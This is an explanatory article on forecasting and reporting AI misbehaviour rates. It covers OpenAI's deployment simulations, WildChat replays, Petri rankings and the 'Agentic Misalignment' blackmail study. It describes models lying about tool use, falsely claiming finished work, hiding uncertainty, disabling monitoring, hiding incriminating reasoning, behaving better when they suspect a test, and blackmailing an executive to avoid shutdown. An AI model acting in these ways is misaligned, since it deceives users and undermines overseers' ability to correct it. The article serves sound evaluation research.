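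A forerunner of the method appeared in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. The later study uses a slightly refined version of the post's list of misaligned behaviours.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of failure, from sexual content to invented tool results.

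The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding product and API. Both the forecasts and the production rates apply only to the remaining conversations. A support company that made the same exclusions would miss every conversation in which a customer attached a photo of a damaged parcel.

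A GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the grader wrongly flags five in every 100,000 acceptable replies, it will do so in both sets, and the measured rates for a very rare failure will agree even if neither set contains a real case.

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Nine of the categories also had scores on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of hard conversations, which allowed 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

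Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so couldn't indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is smaller, with nine out of ten correct against seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about as often as a coin toss would be. Many of those changes were small enough to be partly chance.

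The study also compared each forecast with the failure rate that followed. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

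The correlation is less impressive because some failures are always far more common than others. Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in more than 200 of every 100,000 replies, but gave bad replies about self-harm in only about four or five. Any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate well with the real rates. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, its published production rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's production rates.

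### Comparison with assuming that nothing changes

A developer could therefore skip the simulation and predict that every failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. This table compares the two forecasts for nine of GPT-5.4's categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Actual rate | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning treats as false | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
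| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 |

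The simulation correctly forecast a large rise in lying about tools, which the previous rate could not have done. But the previous rate was closer in five of the nine categories. Over all 20 categories, both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about five for the previous rates.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better than this assumption. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66), so the result doesn't support the hypothesis.

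The scoring rule gives common failures the most weight. The simulation's large loss on false facts and large gain on lying about tools almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Because so few categories dominate the average, we can't tell from this test which method is better in general.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. OpenAI emphasises this comparison in its announcement and doesn't mention the failed test. But those categories were chosen because their rates changed, so the previous rate is bound to be off by at least 1.5 times in them. In the other nine, the previous rate is bound to be nearly right, and the simulation had a smaller error in only three. A developer doesn't know before release which group a failure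 will belong to.

The simulation is still worth running because it can warn developers when a failure is about to become much more common, which is when they most need a warning. They would never get this warning by assuming that rates stay the same. A natural approach is to start from the previous rate and investigate any category where the simulated rate is substantially different.

The study's other registered comparison was with forecasts fitted to Challenging Prompts scores. Its result changed as Williams and colleagues revised the pipeline and corrected errors. The table gives the p-value at each stage; a small value favours the simulation.

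| Version | Against assuming no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Between March and April, the team made the simulation more realistic and replaced its forecasts. They therefore made the April forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not before release.

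The team corrected two errors that had favored its own method. It found the first, which had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak, after seeing the outcomes. The second was that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The signs of the nine score differences can be reversed in 512 ways, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as much as the real result does. Williams and colleagues say this test should not count as confirmatory, because they changed its inputs after seeing the outcomes. The evidence that replaying real traffic forecasts rates better than a hard test is therefore suggestive, and it comes from nine categories and one model.

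### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic with its browser tool but presents it as a web search. This behaviour provides the best evidence for deployment simulation, though it is also the one the method forecast least accurately. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5's conversations, their automatic audit found calculator hacking.

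No earlier model was known to have done this, so the old conversations contained no examples to copy. They only had to contain the kinds of requests that prompt the behavior, whereas an evaluator writing a test set in advance would have had to think of the failure first.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved.

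Chance doesn't explain the error. The GPT-5.2 sample had roughly 200,000 simulated replies, so a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases. The 95% interval for three cases extends only to about 4.4 per 100,000. Something about the simulation must have made the behaviour less common than in production.

### Two sources of error

To find out what, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after GPT-5.4's release. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. If the simulated environment were identical to production, the failure rate would match the production rate except for chance. The error in a forecast then splits into two factors:

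forecast / actual rate = (A / B) × (B / actual rate)

A is GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the original forecast. B is GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on its own conversations. A/B measures the effect of using older conversations, and B divided by the actual rate measures the mismatch between the simulated environment and production. In the formula for R, using older conversations makes the w's wrong, and the environment mismatch makes the f's wrong.

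The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

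The two factors can also cancel out. If the older conversations double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors, but the forecast for the next model may be wrong. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

A developer can check the environment before release by having the old model regenerate its own conversations. In the published figures, GPT-5.2's simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, while its actual rate was 56.0. If the same bias affected GPT-5.4, correcting for it would raise the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4.

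The correction is less useful elsewhere. Across all nine categories with the necessary figures, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The typical error falls only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The check is more useful as a warning, because if a simulation can't reproduce the old model's known rates, its forecasts for the new model don't deserve much confidence.

Older conversations caused smaller errors in this study, but the models were closely related and had similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as the support assistant's new ability to pay refunds.

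While a single model was in use, failure rates in the typical category varied more from week to week than they did between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during those weeks. The study drew conversations from a long window of past traffic, but this later analysis suggests that the most recent weeks would have been a better choice.

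### Simulating tools

A model's reply often depends on the results of tool calls, which are hard to replay. Suppose a customer asked in March where a parcel was, and the order lookup showed that it was in transit. If the new model looks up the same order in May, the result will show that the parcel arrived weeks ago. And if the assistant can cancel orders, the company can't let an untested model cancel real ones during a replay.

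Coding agents have the same problem on a larger scale, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second language model produce the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had access to:

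- the original record, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same call, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only connections to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time with the simulator alone and 49.5% with all four kinds of help. Each kind of help appeared to raise this error rate on its own.

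The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not especially easy to fool. But a score near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't detect a difference, and one it missed might still affect how the new model behaves. The original record is also least useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, as it often will when it fails in a new way.

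A more direct check compares simulated and real failure rates. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real records ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). The simulation forecast more misaligned behaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The tools in a realistic simulator also have to fail sometimes. According to a reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues, models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, including in real traffic. If the simulated tools always worked, the model would encounter fewer of these situations than in production. Unexpected tool failures also often lead to misaligned behaviour, so the forecast failure rate would probably be too low.

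### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts based on both ChatGPT and internal traffic. For GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI simulated internal coding work and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks for comparison.

The graders rated each misaligned action from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. No model reached level 4. The intervals in this table are approximate and treat the two models' results as independent.

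| New model | Tasks | Flags at level 3, new model | Flags at level 3, GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 34 | 73 | 53% | 30% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 42 | 66 | 36% | 6% to 57% |

Running both models on the same tasks is better than comparing a simulated rate for the new model with a production rate for the old one. If the simulated environment lowers both models' failure rates by the same proportion, the percentage reduction is unaffected. The intervals are wide, though, because even 50,000 tasks yield only a few dozen severe failures.

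Some behaviors also got worse in ways the totals don't show. GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol received more flags for moving data out of the systems where it belonged.

The improvement may be overstated, partly because the graders judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning. According to the same system card, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders caught 80% of Sol's severe failures but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

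Those percentages are invented. The real difference is probably smaller for severe failures, because a failure such as deleting someone's data is visible in the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Less severe failures, such as concealing uncertainty, are harder to recognise without the reasoning. A developer could estimate the effect by planting failures in both models' records and measuring what share the graders catch in each.

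The simulation was also less convincing for Astra: the judge mistook its simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring about the suspicions Astra wrote down, but the check can't remove tasks in which it suspected a test without saying so.

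OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk within the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users. Its employees give coding agents different work and different access than the public does, so the w's in the formula are different.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and two much older models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

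Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in production 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore be used to estimate roughly how common a failure is, but it is a weak guide to small differences between models.

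Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.65. They needed an error range of about a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts. An auditor who gets a rate of 20 per 100,000 from WildChat should allow for a production rate between about 2 and 220 per 100,000.

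Replaying WildChat conversations revealed a failure that didn't exist when people wrote them. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in the replays as in real use. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The results therefore reflect differences between the models as well as the peculiarities of an old collection.

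Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, because developers hide it. Sheahan and Carroll graded misaligned behaviour again without the reasoning. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can't easily tell that a model hid its doubts if they appear only in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, as in the others. This figure must use a different measure from the average of 3.6 times, which covers eight categories, including these six. If the six averaged 37 times the error of the other two, the overall average would be far higher than 3.6. A few extreme cases may account for the 37, but larger errors in these categories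 make sense because few of the sampled WildChat conversations give a model a long task to misreport. About 67% of them have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

A company releasing its first assistant, like an outside auditor, has no conversations of its own to replay, but it may have old emails or chats between customers and staff. Replaying those would provide realistic questions, though people may write differently to a machine. As with WildChat, the company should expect a rough estimate and replace it with one based on real traffic as soon as it can.

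### The match with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They collected each model's replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without using a fixed list of failures.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations of many messages to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. The Petri scores came from a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic. Eleven models appeared in both sets, although they had to infer some of the models' names from release dates.

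The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both. This is surprising, because one method uses short, mostly ordinary requests and the other uses invented situations designed to cause trouble.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that a model has a general tendency to behave safely, which shows in ordinary conversations and also governs how it acts when the stakes are high. In that case, evaluators could learn something about rare and serious failures from an easy-to-run test on everyday requests.

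The other explanation, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on ordinary faults. A model that makes things up, follows instructions carelessly or agrees to too much would lose points in both a staged crisis and a normal chat. Both methods would be measuring general quality, and the match between them would be little evidence about deception or sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

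Comparing the rankings separately for each kind of failure could help decide between the two explanations, which an overall score can't do. If models that deceive users more often in Petri's scenarios also do worse on everyday requests, even among models with similar rates of ordinary mistakes, that would support the first explanation.

Release dates may also contribute to the match. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time on both measures, and two rankings that follow the order of release will agree whatever they measure. A ranking of the 11 models by release date alone would be a useful baseline.

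The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order for the 15 models, with five of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

The agreement also covers only the order of the models. Even if Petri's ranking is correct, its scores can't show how often users encounter failures, because the test is designed to provoke them.

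## Reporting a test result so that it is not read as a real-world rate

Suppose the support company's evaluator reports that the assistant "invents refund rules 15% of the time". That figure is correct for the test set, but a manager will probably read it as the rate among customers, which is far lower. The evaluator could have prevented this mistake by claiming only what the evidence supports.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

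A test result can support one or more of the five claims below, which are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a company can know how often a failure happens without knowing what causes it.

1. The failure can occur. One recorded case is enough, as long as the evaluator keeps the whole conversation and the documents the assistant had, so that others can check that the rule is invented. "In a test with a fictional shop's documents, the assistant told a customer that opened headphones qualify for a refund within 60 days. The documents contain no such rule."
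2. A particular condition causes it. The evaluator runs the same conversations with and without the condition, changes nothing else, and repeats them often enough to rule out ordinary variation. "When we deleted the outdated returns page from 1,000 test conversations with contradictory documents, the number with an invented rule fell from 400 to 1."
3. A detector catches it. This takes planted failures that resemble the assistant's own, plus sound conversations to measure false alarms. "Our monitor flagged 180 of 200 invented rules that we planted in copies of real conversations (90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 94%). It also flagged 10 of 1,000 sound conversations (1%, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%)."
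4. One model fails more often than another on these inputs. Both models need the same inputs, the same number of attempts and a grader that is equally accurate on each. "On a test set with equal numbers of covered, silent and contradictory questions, the new model invented a rule in 8.1% of conversations and the current model in 15.0%. The new model did worse on covered questions, which are the ones most customers ask."
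5. The failure occurs at this rate in this traffic. The evaluator needs a random sample of that traffic, a stated unit and a correction for the grader's errors. "In March, the assistant invented a refund rule in 0.28% of conversations (95% interval 0.19% to 0.40%). Staff checked a random sample of 10,000 against the policy documents. The sample leaves out customers who don't allow us to analyse their conversations."

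A reweighted test result or a replay of old conversations estimates a real-world rate only under certain assumptions, so those assumptions should be in the same sentence as the number. The company might write, "If our test questions resemble our customers' questions, and the mix stays as it was in March, we expect the assistant to invent a rule in 0.2% to 0.7% of conversations."

In most of these examples, the condition comes before the number. Managers and journalists tend to quote one sentence at a time, and a condition at the start of a sentence is harder to drop than one in a later paragraph.

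### How four recent papers word the limit

Four papers from 2026 state that their numbers are not real-world rates. Wang's *Callability Is Not Operability* tests how the design of software tools affects the AI agents that use them. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* presents BENCH-C, a collection of degraded images. *WorldCoder-Bench* tests models on writing interactive 3D scenes that run in a web browser. *AIFaultBench*, by Shah, Rahman and Khomh, collects real bugs from AI software.

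| Source | A prominent number | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | 56.9 percentage points fewer duplicated actions | Runs in which the tool's reply was deliberately lost |
| BENCH-C | 23% of correct answers become wrong | Correct answers to questions chosen partly because degraded images change models' answers |
| *WorldCoder-Bench* | Two kinds of error account for 83.6% of failures | 596 programs that failed every test of how the scene responds to actions |
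| Shah and colleagues | 84.7% of bugs reproduced | 770 bug reports chosen partly for being detailed |

Wang says the study is for "mechanism identification, not for estimating how frequently each failure occurs in production". In one experiment, an agent asks a tool to make a change, the tool makes it, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the change happened, and if it tries again it may make the change twice. Wang ran the same tasks with an ordinary tool and with one designed to make repeated requests safe, and kept everything else the same, so the experiment is good evidence about causes.

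To estimate the real-world benefit from the 56.9 points, a company also has to know how often replies get lost. If the support assistant's refund tool loses one reply in 10,000, the safer design would prevent about 57 double refunds per million replies. At a loss rate of one in a million, it would prevent about one double refund per two million replies.

Wang's abstract only partly applies the disclaimer. It limits two improvements of 100 percentage points to "matched failure treatments", but gives the 56.9 figure without that condition. The 100-point results also have a 95% interval of 100 to 100, which makes them look certain. Wang calculated the intervals by resampling the results, and resampling 72 identical results always gives the same value.

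BENCH-C's disclaimer matters because of how its designers chose the questions. They kept 849 of 4,000, partly because three small models changed their answers as the images got worse. When 13 other models answered the 849 questions, 12% of their answers went from right to wrong as the images were degraded. If the rejected questions had never produced such a change, the share across all 4,000 would have been 2.6%. Some of them presumably would have, so the actual share is probably between 2.6% and 12%.

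The BENCH-C abstract avoids implying a real-world rate. It discloses the selection and claims only that mild degradation "can" improve accuracy while making a model's answers less reliable. The wording is less careful in the body of the paper, which calls this kind of trade-off "common" based on a count of combinations of degradation type and severity that the designers chose.

*WorldCoder-Bench* warns in a figure caption that its error shares use different denominators and are "not population failure-rate estimates". Two kinds of error were the main problem in 83.6% of the 596 programs that failed completely on the tests of actions. Nine models attempted the 205 main tasks, for 1,845 planned programs. If all 596 complete failures come from those tasks, the two kinds of error were the main problem in about 27% of the planned programs. The same part of the paper reports crash rates out of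 all 205 tasks for each model, so readers can't compare them directly with the error shares.

The abstract says that these two kinds of error dominate "failures", without mentioning that the analysis excludes programs that failed only partly. It also gives the best model's score on the main tasks, 27.8%, without saying that the designers chose those tasks for their difficulty. The nine models average 21.7% on the main tasks and 36.0% on a broader set of 1,621 tasks. The paper does explain in its results that neither set is a random sample of what people ask for.

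The "return on automation" in *WorldCoder-Bench* is even easier to mistake for a real-world result. It estimates the value of the human work that a model supplies for each dollar it costs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks first at about $19,150 per dollar, although 42.4% of its programs crashed. The formula values a program that scores 10% at a tenth of a working one, though a customer probably wouldn't. *WorldCoder-Bench* acknowledges that the metric doesn't measure actual savings, but readers may assume it does because it is expressed in dollars.

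Shah and colleagues warn that the share of AIFaultBench's bugs found in each kind of system, and the share they could reproduce, are properties of the dataset. Readers may be especially tempted to generalise these percentages because the bugs are real. The researchers began with 977,172 closed reports from popular public projects, sampled 1,000 candidates across six kinds of system, and kept the 770 that contained enough information. The largest of the six kinds supplies 39.9% of the bugs and the smallest 3.1%, but these shares depend partly on how the researchers sampled.

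The 84.7% is probably too high for ordinary bug reports, because Shah and colleagues favoured reports with error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem. Their abstract fairly presents the number as the result of attempts on these 770 bugs. Real bugs alone, like the public incidents discussed earlier, can't provide a failure rate.

All four disclaimers are correct, but none appears in an abstract, which is the part most people read. Wang could fix this with a few extra words in the abstract: "When we deliberately dropped the reply to a completed action, the safer tool reduced duplicated actions by 56.9 percentage points."

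### The 96% blackmail rate

The best-known misreading of this kind followed *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in June 2025. The study tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the most famous scenario, a model managing a company's email reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair.

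The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The study shows that the models could choose blackmail. It also gives evidence about why, because the models almost never blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. It gives weaker evidence about how the models compare. With 100 runs, the 95% interval for a result of 96% is about 90% to 99%, but this reflects only the variation between runs of one scenario. Another scenario could produce a very different percentage or put the models in a different order.

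Lynch and colleagues did not present the percentages as real-world rates. They wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. They also explained that they had deliberately limited the models' options and forced a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real agent would usually have other things to try. They had also put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail unusually obvious.

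The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is some evidence that recognising a test makes the model behave better. But the two groups depend on the model's own conclusion, so the runs in them may differ in other ways too.

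The press mostly reported the numbers without the test conditions. VentureBeat's headline cited an "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives", but the scenario had only one executive, who was fictional. TechCrunch's headline said that most AI models "will resort to blackmail", while the article reported Anthropic's view that this is uncommon today. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that AI models were already blackmailing companies.

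*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming AI more generally, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and weak controls, and were too quick to describe behaviour in terms of human motives. A related objection to the blackmail scenario is that it reads like a thriller in which blackmail is the obvious next scene, so a model may be continuing the story instead of protecting itself.

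The main defence of the study is that a stress test is meant to show what a model will do in a bad situation before it happens in real life. This is a good defence, because a company that plans to give an agent unsupervised access to its email should know that the model may treat blackmail as an acceptable option. The objection about stories doesn't remove the danger, since a threat can harm the executive who receives it whatever led the model to write it.

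But the defence doesn't depend on the 96%, because the warning to companies would be much the same if the model had chosen blackmail in 40% of runs. The percentage is mainly useful for comparing models, or versions of the same model, on this scenario.

To estimate a real-world rate, we would need to know how often agents encounter a similar situation and how often they attempt blackmail when they do. Nobody has measured either number. If the situation arose in one of every ten million tasks, and the 96% rate applied there too, a billion tasks would lead to about 96 blackmail attempts. A summary that journalists could safely quote might read: "In a fictional scenario that left few alternatives to blackmail, Claude Opus 4 attempted it in 96 of 100 runs. We know of no case in real use."

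### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three documents in early 2026 that are relevant to how evaluators should report results. They have different purposes, and none sets binding rules.

The first, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January as an initial public draft of voluntary practices. One practice is to report "qualified claims", meaning claims stated with their limits. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft also advises evaluators not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers.

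Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports qualifying claims. Its researchers, who had tested 14 models and run each task five times, also want evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs, because two models with the same average can fail in different ways.

For example, the support assistant's 5% failure rate on silent questions could mean that it always invents a rule for the same 50 of the 1,000 questions. The company could then write the 50 missing policies. But the rate could also mean that the assistant has a one-in-20 chance of inventing a rule on every question, in which case writing 50 policies would hardly help. The Princeton researchers also want people who make claims about a model to state whether a person will check its work, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for a model that assists a person but not for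 one that acts alone.

NIST's AI 800-3, introduced in February, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different confidence intervals. Suppose an evaluator asks the assistant 100 silent questions ten times each, and it always invents a rule for five of them and never for the others. The failure rate on these 100 questions is 5%, with hardly any uncertainty. The best estimate for similar questions in general is also 5%, but the interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3% because the test contains only 100 questions.

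NIST asks evaluators to say whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions. The distinction also affects comparisons, because two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. Even generalized accuracy is not accuracy in real use, because it covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Results from a test full of contradictory returns pages, for example, generalize only to other contradictory returns pages.

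The third document, AI 800-4, is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a finished report on monitoring AI after release. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues call tests before release valuable, but say that most take place in controlled environments that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". The report mainly lists unsolved problems, and the practitioners they consulted repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. In August, NIST (2026) published a draft of another document, AI 200-2, on assessing the effects of AI in real use.

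The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It warns that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

There is less international guidance on this point. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) states that the interpretation of results is "not in scope". It also excludes adversarial testing and evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. It therefore does not explain how to report something like the blackmail study.

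### A checklist for readers

Four questions help a reader decide what a reported percentage means:

- Who chose the inputs? If the evaluators wrote or selected them, the percentage depends on their choices as well as on the model. If they drew a random sample, the next thing to ask is what they drew it from.
- What is the denominator? It could be replies, conversations or users, or only the runs in which someone had already planted the trigger.
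- Who graded the outputs? For a rare failure, the report should also give the grader's false-positive rate.
- Which traffic did the evaluators leave out? Common exclusions are business customers, conversations with attached files, other languages and people who don't allow analysis of their data.

If a report doesn't answer the first two questions, its percentage shows at most that the failure can occur.
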